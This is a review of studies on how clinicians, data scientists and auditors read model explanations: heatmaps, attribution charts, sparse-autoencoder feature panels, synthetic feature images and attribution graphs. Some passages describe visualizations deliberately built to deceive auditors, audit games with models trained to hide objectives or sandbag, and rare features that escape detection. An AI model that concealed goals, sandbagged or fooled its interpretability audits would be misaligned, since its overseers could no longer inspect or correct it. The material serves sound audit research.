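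The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The team had trained a network to predict age and presented it to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heatmap marked bones outside the lungs, because bone density reveals age. The unbiased model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia showed a yellow cloud over one lung. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another model, which was biased by body weight and whose heatmap marked fat tissue.

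| | Accuracy | Change from working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 73.0% | |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Sound model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The heatmaps offset about a fifth of the harm from the biased models, a gain of 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true gain may be zero or may be almost two thirds of the loss. The experiment therefore rules out a full repair but not a moderate benefit.

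The unbiased model's heatmaps, which marked lungs, added only 1.5 points, about the same as the biased models' heatmaps, which marked bones. If many clinicians had used the heatmaps to spot the bias, the gain should have been much larger with the biased models.

One reason may be that the clinicians weren't looking for bias. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two thirds of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased. But a warning might not have been enough. In the 2022 experiment on dog classifiers, a warning made no difference to the median ratings of people who were shown heatmaps. Jabbour thinks that clinicians have to understand both what a heatmap is and what a particular one means.

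The clinicians may also have noticed the highlighted bones without knowing what to do about them. An 80-year-old can have pneumonia, so highlighted bones don't prove the rating wrong. Nobody asked the clinicians whether the model was fit for use, and each saw only three ratings from biased models. An auditor who saw highlighted bones in 50 heatmaps from one model would be much more likely to recognise the pattern. The result is stronger evidence against relying on heatmaps to protect patients at the bedside than against using them in an audit.

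### Boxes and example X-rays

A team based mainly at Johns Hopkins University tested two other ways of explaining advice on chest X-rays. The participants were 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician looked at eight X-rays and received a diagnosis for each from a supposed AI assistant, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. They could accept, change or reject each diagnosis.

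Half of the physicians saw boxes on the X-ray marking the areas the diagnosis was based on. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's. Three radiologists had made both kinds of explanation by hand, so the experiment shows how physicians respond to a well-placed highlight, without the errors an attribution method would add.

| Advice | Explanation | Right diagnoses | Seconds spent on the advice |
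|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Boxes | 92.8% | 19.0 |
| Correct | Example X-ray | 85.3% | 22.7 |
| Wrong | Boxes | 23.6% | 19.6 |
| Wrong | Example X-ray | 26.1% | 23.5 |

When the advice was correct, physicians made significantly more correct diagnoses with boxes than with examples. About 60% of this advantage came from two of the eight cases, a hiatus hernia and a rib fracture. For the fracture, 64% of physicians with boxes were right, compared with 46% of those with an example, probably because a box shows where to look for a thin crack and an X-ray of someone else's broken rib does not.

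Wrong advice greatly reduced physicians' accuracy with either explanation, and they reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time. Physicians did worse with boxes than with examples in four cases and better in the other four, and the overall difference was not significant. Each physician received wrong advice only twice, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether boxes or examples made physicians more likely to follow wrong advice than a diagnosis alone would have.

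The researchers nevertheless warn that boxes may increase overreliance. They measured "simple trust", which is how much a physician's diagnosis agreed with the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering it. Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. But a box on a familiar image takes less time to look at than a second X-ray. If two physicians accept the same advice after checking it equally carefully, but one takes 10 seconds and the other takes 20 because there is an extra image to study, the first gets twice the trust score. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups when the advice was wrong, so the higher scores may largely reflect the shorter viewing time.

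The type of explanation affected the physicians' accuracy when the advice was correct, but not their confidence. In the artery experiment, students with the worse colormap were also about as confident as the others. Neither group's confidence would have shown the designers which display worked better.

### Heatmaps added to a prediction

In many medical products, the doctor would see the model's prediction anyway, and the designer has to decide whether to add a heatmap. *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of adding one, with ten ophthalmologists and 1,796 photographs of the retina. The doctors graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, either without assistance, with the algorithm's grades, or with its grades and an Integrated Gradients heatmap.

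Ophthalmology 360 reports that for moderate or worse disease, doctors were 79% accurate working alone, 88% with the grades, and 89% with both the grades and the heatmap. The grades therefore raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, and adding the heatmap raised it by about one more.

The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that doctors who saw the system's predictions and heatmaps became less accurate on patients without retinopathy. There is no grade below "no disease", so any wrong grade for a healthy eye is an overdiagnosis. Ophthalmology 360 reports that specificity, the share of patients below the moderate threshold whom doctors placed below it, stayed high. Most of the additional errors were therefore probably healthy eyes graded as mildly diseased. A heatmap could encourage this error by drawing attention to a harmless speck that the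 doctor would otherwise have ignored.

The doctors' confidence rose with assistance, and the same review suggests that it rose most when they had both predictions and heatmaps. If so, the heatmaps made doctors more confident but hardly more accurate, at least for the more serious cases. The doctors also took longer with assistance at first, but the extra time shrank with practice, most for those with heatmaps.

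A later study found a similarly small benefit on brain scans. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans each. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well. The gain from adding the map amounts to about seven of 875 readings and was not significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so even this gain could come from practice or a second look.

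In a survey mentioned in the same review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for understandability and trust. The survey did not measure whether the explanations improved their diagnoses, so it doesn't contradict the small gains in the experiments.

### Data scientists and planted problems

People who build models have a task closer to auditing. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the researchers had planted several faults in it.

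Six participants used a generalized additive model, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds the curves up:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{education}) + f_3(\text{hours}) + \dots$$

Here *p* is the probability of a high income. The software can draw each curve exactly, without using an attribution method to estimate what the model did. The other five participants used SHAP charts of a model made of decision trees.

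| Problem | What participants had to deal with | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal workers listed under three different names | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Education entered both as a category and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
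| Outdated data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 |
| Too few examples | A request to improve the model from 20 of its errors | 8 |

The last two problems were much easier to notice because the questions nearly revealed them. Participants noticed the other four in only 11 of 44 cases (25%), even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

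People can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate chart, as some did with the missing ages. Every altered record belonged to a high earner, so the model learned that being exactly 38 made a high income much more likely. The charts correctly showed a spike at 38. One participant remarked on the spike but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found the same pattern and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test used the same altered records as the model, so it could only confirm the spike.

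Other mistakes came from how the charts were drawn. The charts' axes covered different ranges, but many participants compared the bars as if the ranges were the same. One participant who noticed the difference wondered whether they were supposed to measure the segments of SHAP's force plot with calipers. Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and freely available, even though they did not understand the numbers.

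Kaur and colleagues studied only 11 people and had no comparison group, so they could not show that the charts caused the misplaced trust. Participants without charts might have missed even more.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the input names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw these nonsensical charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for deployment and were not significantly more likely to mention any suspicion. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants gave the model a favourable deployment rating.

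Several participants made up reasons for what they saw. One person with the rearranged charts thought it made sense that a married, white, college-educated man should earn a lot. Another, with the genuine charts, explained that widowed people earn more because they inherit. Almost any ranking of familiar inputs such as age and marital status can be plausibly explained, so these inputs are a poor test of whether a chart is right.

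Few participants could say what the score axis on the charts meant:

| Description of the score axis | Chart for one prediction | Chart for one input | Chart for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Not understood | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Many participants thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true incomes. In the additive model, a score of 1 for age means that age multiplies the odds of a high income by about 2.7. Readers cannot tell this from an axis labelled only "Score".

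In the survey, people read additive-model charts more accurately than SHAP charts, found them less demanding, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were nonsensical. The two groups also saw different models, but both models were about 90% accurate, so the charts more likely explain the differences.

### Charts that come too easily

The survey had no group without charts either. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, included such a group in an experiment with 119 practitioners, using the same income data with two planted faults. Two groups received ready-made charts, two received interactive tools with many more options, and a control group examined the model with ordinary code. All participants answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

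| Group | Correct | Minutes for five questions | Mental effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| Additive-model charts | 44.2% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard (interactive) | 40.9% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool (interactive) | 41.7% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The control group did significantly better than each of the others. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, stopping at the first answer that seems good enough, which people can get from a chart immediately. The researchers had hoped that interactive tools would make people think more carefully, but those tools only took more effort to use. One participant complained about the number of colours, words and switches.

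The four groups with tools got 199 of 470 answers right (42%), which is not significantly better than chance. Each question had five possible answers, two of which counted as correct, so random guessing would give 40%.

Kaur and colleagues emphasise that people with tools often chose plausible answers. But three of the five options were plausible by design, so guessing would produce a plausible answer 60% of the time, exactly the rate in these groups. The totals therefore don't show whether participants were satisfied with a plausible chart or clicked through the survey in less than a minute per question.

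Random assignment should have spread careless participants evenly across the groups, but it may not have if many of them dropped out of the harder control task. The researchers worried about this, so they gave the control group links and hints to keep people from leaving.

For at least one question, a control participant who clicked on the hint saw the same kind of chart that the other groups saw from the start. The control group used about three of the five hints on average, twice as many as the groups with ready-made charts. The result therefore suggests that practitioners do better when they have to look for the evidence themselves, read the documentation and write some code, but it doesn't show that they are better off without charts.

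People who were more confident in their answers were less accurate (a correlation of −0.25). This may reflect the difference between the groups, since the control group was both less confident and more accurate. But in the 2020 survey, people who were more confident that they understood the charts read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). Confidence may be a reasonable guide to how well people read values off a chart, but not to how well they notice that the obvious conclusion is wrong, which is a different skill.

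### Looking for bugs in image classifiers

Both studies by Kaur and colleagues used tables of census data. *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) studied developers looking for faults in image classifiers. The developers used both visual and textual explanations. They followed no standard procedure and alternated between searching for particular images and browsing. Some settled on a fault after seeing only a few images. Müller cites the study as evidence that saliency maps can lead people to misjudge which parts of an image influence the model's output.

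*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) presents generalizing from examples as one of the main uses of explanations, because several cases that surprise an engineer for the same reason may point to a wider weakness in the model. But an engineer who doesn't check more cases can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose a classifier relies on the background in 10% of its images. Someone who looks at five random heatmaps has a 59% chance of seeing none of these cases, and may conclude that the model is sound. If two of the five happen to show the problem, the same person may conclude that the model always relies on the background.

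Interviews can't show how often developers make either mistake, but Balayn and colleagues recommend interfaces that guide the search and offer several kinds of explanation. Practitioners in the 2024 experiment did not benefit from more interactive tools, which is a reason to be careful with this advice.

### What experience changes

Specialists get more out of a model's advice in some respects. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy* reports that in the study of retinal images, with the model's assistance, general ophthalmologists became only as accurate as the algorithm, while retina specialists began to outperform it. The retina specialists must therefore have corrected some of its errors or added knowledge of their own.

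In the Johns Hopkins experiment, radiologists were also better than other physicians at recognising bad advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, compared with a difference of 0.39 for the other physicians. But both groups had higher simple-trust scores when the advice came with boxes, whether or not it was right.

When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the assistant's stated confidence was low, and other physicians only if it was high. The researchers suggest that non-specialists were swayed by boxes shown with high confidence, while specialists were sceptical of examples shown with low confidence. However, the researchers had also drawn tighter boxes and chosen more typical examples when the stated confidence was high, so the physicians may have responded to the quality of the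 explanation rather than the confidence percentage.

Non-specialists may gain the most from good advice because they have more to learn. In another X-ray study, described in AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the physicians who benefited were those without special training. Both they and the specialists rated AI advice higher than advice from a human expert.

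In the 2020 survey, data scientists who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was only −0.27, so experience accounts for about 7% of the variation in confidence, though Kaur and colleagues call the link strong. The analysis was exploratory. In the 2024 experiment, experience did not predict satisficing. People who had spent more time with such tools were somewhat less likely to be misled by the answer that looked most obvious on the chart, but experience explained only about 9% of the variation.

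Individual answers in the survey fit this weak relationship. One participant with two months of experience worried about the spike for people in their late thirties, because they would soon be older and the model did not allow for that. Another, with four years of experience, looked at charts with the names of the inputs rearranged and saw no red flags.

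## Feature panels and graphs used to inspect networks

Heatmaps and bar charts link a model's output to parts of its input. Researchers look at features inside the network to find out what happens in between. A large model has far more features than anyone can inspect, and a single feature may respond to thousands of inputs, so a display can show only a small selection. The choice of examples can therefore affect what readers conclude more than the choice of colours does.

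### What a feature panel contains

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore split up the activity of a whole layer with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network. For each token, the layer's activity is a list of numbers *x*. The autoencoder converts this into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from the few entries that remain:

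$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b$$

Each *d* is a direction in the layer's activity, each *z* is the strength of one feature, and *b* is a constant. In the standard version, training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

A larger sparsity penalty (λ) leaves fewer features active at once. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Each autoencoder had 73,728 features to represent the layer's 2,304 numbers, and in one setting about 160 features were active per token.

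Training does not name the features, so people have to work out what each one responds to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) introduced a browser for features from a small, one-layer language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. A typical panel shows the texts that activate a feature most, with the active words in colour, and statistics that include a histogram of activation strengths.

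Readers can misread the coloured words in the same ways as in experiments with highlighted text, such as by giving long words too much importance. If the colour scale runs up to the feature's own maximum, a weak feature looks as vivid as a strong one. A language model often writes the label. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated a feature most strongly and asked for a concise description, so the label depended on the same extreme examples that a reader would see.

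### How strong examples make a feature look pure

Suppose a feature with the label "poison" is active on 10,000 words in a collection of texts, at strengths from 0 to 10:

| Strength | Activations | About poison | Share about poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| 6–8 | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| 4–6 | 600 | 360 | 60% |
| 2–4 | 2,200 | 660 | 30% |
| 0–2 | 7,000 | 350 | 5% |

A panel with the 20 strongest examples would contain at most one that is not about poison, and an auditor would reasonably conclude that the feature detects poison. Other ways of choosing examples give a very different impression of the same feature:

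| Examples on the panel | Share about poison |
|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | at least 95% |
| Equal numbers from each of the five intervals | 57% |
| Random activations, with stronger ones more likely | about 30% |
| Random activations | 16% |

The relevant figure depends on what the auditor wants to know. Strong activations change the layer's activity more, so the top examples are a fair guide to what the feature does when it dominates. But if the auditor wants to use the feature to flag texts about poison, flagging every activation will produce false alarms 84% of the time. Flagging only activations above a strength of 6 will be right 92% of the time but will miss 88% of the activations that are about poison.

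A panel that shows only activating texts will also leave out every text about poison that doesn't activate the feature. If the collection has 5,000 words about poison, the feature is inactive on 3,446 of them.

The histogram could show the auditor that strong activations are rare, but its scale matters too. On a linear vertical axis, the bar for the top interval is 0.7% as tall as the bar for the bottom one, which is one or two pixels in a chart 200 pixels high. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 1, it is 44% as tall, so it is easy to see but makes strong activations look much more common than they are.

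From 2023 on, Anthropic's panels added examples from across the activation range. These show the mix of text that activates a feature such as "poison" at intermediate strengths, though what readers see depends on how the designer divides the range. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the panels sample from evenly spaced intervals of strength instead of deciles, which each contain a tenth of the activations. In the example, only one of the five intervals covers strengths below 2, but seven of the ten deciles would.

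The post's main example is a feature that Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic used automatic ratings of how well a feature's description fits a text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). According to the post, the median text that activated the feature was "irrelevant" to the bridge, so the name was like calling water "the drowning liquid". This objection is fair if the label is meant to describe every activation, but the label could still be right about the strong activations, which probably affect the model's behaviour most.

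Sampling also affects tests of the label. Korznikov and colleagues had a second copy of GPT-4o-mini use each label to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. The feature was active on half of them, at varying strengths. Suppose the label "poison" leads to correct predictions for all 50 inactive texts, but only for those active texts that are about poison. If the active texts are a random sample, roughly 8 of the 50 are about poison and the label scores 58%, compared with 78% if they come equally from the five intervals.

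### One neuron with three meanings

The choice of text collection can mislead an auditor even if the panel samples the whole activation range. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron in the last layer. The strongest examples for neuron 221 had a clear theme in each of three collections, but not the same one:

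- In questions from the website Quora, people asked what a song meant.
- In passages from Wikipedia, the sentence began with a date and reported an event.
- In novels, someone took an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

An auditor who saw a panel from any one of the three collections would have had good reason to choose a specific label, but that label would have conflicted with the other two collections.

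To measure how readily people see such patterns, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing how the program had chosen them. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of neurons), and the rest contained random sentences.

| Ten sentences shown | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
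|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, so a clear theme among a neuron's top examples is weak evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent the theme. At least one annotator saw a pattern in more than half of even the sets of random sentences. Annotators also differed widely. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

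Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences produce similar activity in BERT, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to be alike. The four collections also occupy different regions, so each has a different group of similar sentences at its edge.

The experiment was small, since 25 sets of top sentences can cover all four collections for only six neurons. Some meanings stayed consistent across collections. In about 1.6% of the word-neuron pairs that the researchers checked, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer as activation rose in all four collections, which is far more than chance would produce. But an auditor can't distinguish these neurons from the others using a panel of ten sentences from one collection.

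Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) therefore used The Pile, a mixture of many text collections, and checked that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

### Predicting what activates a unit

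If a panel gives people a correct understanding of a feature, they should be able to predict which new inputs will activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with units of an image classifier in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a unit strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Beside the photographs was a panel of nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly.

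The images on the panel were either photographs or synthetic feature images. To make a synthetic image, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. In theory, this isolates what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most will also contain beaks and blue sky, while a synthetic image need only contain feathers.

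In practice, the ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. They were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster. The second experiment, with 23 people, varied the panel's design:

| Panel | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

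The fuller panel raised accuracy by 18 points with photographs and 8 points with synthetic images. Several participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. These images help rule out explanations. For example, if blue sky appears in both the strongly and weakly activating images, the unit probably doesn't respond to it. People familiar with such networks did no better than laypeople, and units that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

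Photographs lost their advantage in a harder task. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy activated the unit more. They recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of 50 in each of five conditions, four with different panels and one with none. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images and between 66% and 67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere but the most important patch. It was 60% without a panel. Each person answered 18 questions, so a panel added about one right answer. Even without a panel, people can often guess that covering a dog's head matters more than covering the grass, whatever the unit responds to.

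These experiments used the easiest photographs, from the two ends of the unit's activation range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) also tested less extreme ones. It first compared nine networks, with at least 63 participants and 84 randomly chosen units for each. When the panel showed photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine. None of the newer and larger networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

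For two of the networks, the researchers then kept the panel the same but took the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, with an equivalent change at the weak end. Accuracy fell sharply when the panel showed photographs, and almost to chance when it showed synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the easiest in the harder ones.

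Photographs at the 99th percentile still activate the unit very strongly. In a collection of a million, only about 10,000 activate it more. The researchers also checked whether the photographs with weaker activations might belong to a separate cluster with its own meaning, but the activations tapered off smoothly. The experiment is the best evidence that the problem in the "poison" example affects people's judgments. People learn about the strongest activations from extreme examples, but most of an audit concerns weaker ones. However, the panels always contained extreme examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether examples from the whole range would have helped.

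### Synthetic images that look better and synthetic images that mislead

Newer methods produce synthetic images that people find much easier to recognise. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) introduced a method that starts from real photographs, such as members of a class or patches that activate a unit strongly, and records how activity is distributed in several layers of the network. The method then adjusts a synthetic image until it produces a similar distribution, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. For units inside the network, it also weights the activity by relevance to the unit, so that grass behind a bird doesn't appear in an image for a beak detector.

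In a study, 58 participants gave high ratings to VITAL's images far more often than to those of earlier methods, both for matching a class name and for matching the photographs that activated a unit. Participants' own descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the correct class. The study compared VITAL only with other synthetic methods, not with photographs, which had outperformed synthetic images in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

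The ratings also measure whether people recognise an image, not whether it helps them predict what the network will do. VITAL copies statistics from real photographs, so its images should look more like the class even if the network relies on only part of what they show. Suppose a network recognises a fish mainly by the hands of the angler holding it. A realistic image of a fish in someone's hands would get a high rating, but an auditor couldn't tell from it that the network relied mainly on the hands.

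Synthetic images can also be deliberately deceptive. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a small circuit that gives a unit one behaviour for photographs and another for synthetic images. Suppose *F* responds to feathers and *D* to doughnuts. The circuit adds a detector *E*, which is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and combines them with a very large constant *k*:

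$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E))$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero and *A* equals *F*, so the unit responds to feathers. For a synthetic image, the second term is zero and *A* equals *D*, so a program that generates an image to maximize *A* draws a doughnut. Applying this method to the whole last layer of a classifier changed its accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same synthetic image, without any loss of accuracy.

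A developer could use such a trick to hide something from a regulator, though Geirhos and colleagues think this scenario is rarely plausible. They therefore also tested an ordinary, unaltered classifier. If a synthetic image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for synthetic images resembled those for photographs of the same class about as little as the activations for photographs of other classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Like the randomization tests of saliency maps, this check can reveal that a visualization is misleading, but passing it doesn't prove that the visualization is accurate.

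Geirhos and colleagues also proved, more generally, that without strong assumptions about the network, knowing which images activate a unit most and least doesn't guarantee a better prediction of its activation on a new image than guessing the value halfway between the two extremes. This is because two functions can have the same highest and lowest points and differ almost everywhere else. The same reasoning applies to a panel of top-activating texts. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to suggest ideas rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

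### Convincing features from random networks

A feature can have an accurate label even if the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

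A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder. It was then given the label and texts with marked words, and judged whether the marks were in the right places. For the largest model studied, the scores with trained weights overlapped with those with random weights. Scores were near chance in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it occurred. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between the two in their one-layer model.

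This is possible because text has structure before a model processes it. The word "giraffe" is rare and always enters a given model as the same list of numbers. Random weights scramble the list in the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still find a direction that is active only on "giraffe". The label "giraffe" would then be accurate, even though the network has learned nothing about giraffes.

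Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here *p* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top examples. *H* is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, *H* rose in later layers, as it should if features there represent ideas that different words can express. In random models, it tended to stay low. An auditor can look for the same sign on a panel. A feature that activates on "giraffe", "tall animal" and "long neck" is better evidence of learning than one that activates only on "giraffe". Heap and colleagues stress that they are criticizing the average scores and do not claim that features from trained models are meaningless.

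Korznikov and colleagues extended the criticism to the autoencoder. They made artificial data from 3,200 known features so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An auditor looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour could therefore browse every panel without finding its feature, because the autoencoder never separated it out.

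They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts random. The mildest restriction came closest to matching ordinary training, with an average label score of 0.87 compared with 0.90. It let each feature's direction move until its cosine similarity to the random starting point was 0.8. That leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction at this limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to some useful direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers randomly chose which inputs would activate each feature and kept that choice fixed, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. These results are a good reason to compare panels with a random baseline, but they don't show that training the autoencoder is useless.

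### How editing shapes an attribution graph

A panel describes one feature. An attribution graph, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, shows how features affect one another while a language model processes a single prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the candidates for the next word. An arrow shows how much one node contributes to another. Researchers calculate the arrows by replacing part of the model with a more readable substitute built from features, and they add error nodes for whatever the substitute doesn't reproduce.

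The full graph is far too large to read, so a program prunes the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state that contains Chicago is" with "Springfield", and its effects on the answer divide up like this:

| Route to "Springfield" | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|
| From "Chicago" through "Illinois" | 35% |
| Directly from "Chicago" | 15% |
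| 100 other routes | 0.5% each |

If the program removes every route that contributes less than 5% of the effect, the graph shows the model identifying the state and then its capital, along with a shortcut. If the cutoff is 20%, the shortcut disappears and the model seems to reason only in two steps. The first graph omits half of the effect, and the second omits 65%. The 100 weak routes missing from both graphs might be noise, or they might be a memorised association spread over many features. The cutoff that gives the simplest graph may therefore hide evidence an auditor needs, as the threshold of a mask over a photograph can.

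Researchers then group similar nodes by hand, and the reader sees only the grouping they chose, even if another is also defensible. The "Illinois" node might combine features for towns in Illinois, Illinois politics and Midwestern states. The feature for Midwestern states would also be active for Ohio, so another researcher might put it in a group called "US states". That graph would suggest that the model first identifies the question as being about a state, and the step through Illinois would look weaker.

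Node labels in graphs usually come from feature panels and have the same weaknesses. A label describes a feature's strongest activations, but the feature may be only weakly active on the prompt. If the "poison" feature appeared in a graph with a strength of 3, there would be only a 30% chance that the text was about poison, but the node would still be labeled "poison".

Researchers can test a graph by changing the features in it. If they suppress the "Illinois" group and activate features for Texas instead, the answer should change to "Austin". If it does, the model does use the state to reach its answer. This wouldn't show that the routes pruned from the graph are unimportant, or that the model works the same way on another prompt.

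### What audit exercises can measure

In an audit exercise, researchers plant a problem in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* with a language model they had trained to pursue a concealed aim. Successful investigators combined methods including sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the format to models that deliberately perform below their ability.

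These exercises are closer to a real audit than the prediction experiments are, because the investigators have to decide where to look. The exercises can show that a set of tools is enough to expose a planted problem, but it is hard to tell how much any one display contributed. For example, an investigator who finds a suspicious phrase in the training data can search for a matching feature, and the panel then confirms an idea that came from elsewhere. Investigators also need to examine some models without planted problems, so that researchers can measure false alarms.

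To isolate the effect of a panel's design, researchers have to vary the design while keeping the features the same. Borowski and colleagues did this for image units by varying the number and type of examples. Bolukbasi, Heap, Korznikov and their colleagues each used a fixed format for language features, and Heap's and Korznikov's studies used scores from a language model instead of human readers. Their results therefore can't show how much the format would change an auditor's verdict. A direct test could give two groups of auditors the same features from a faulty model and a sound one. One group would see only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and the other would see texts from the whole activation range.

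## Display rules for safety audits

Radiologists, eye doctors and earth scientists had to agree on how to turn numbers into shades and colours long before anyone audited a neural network. Some adopted formal standards, others relied on advice, and researchers have measured the results in a few cases.

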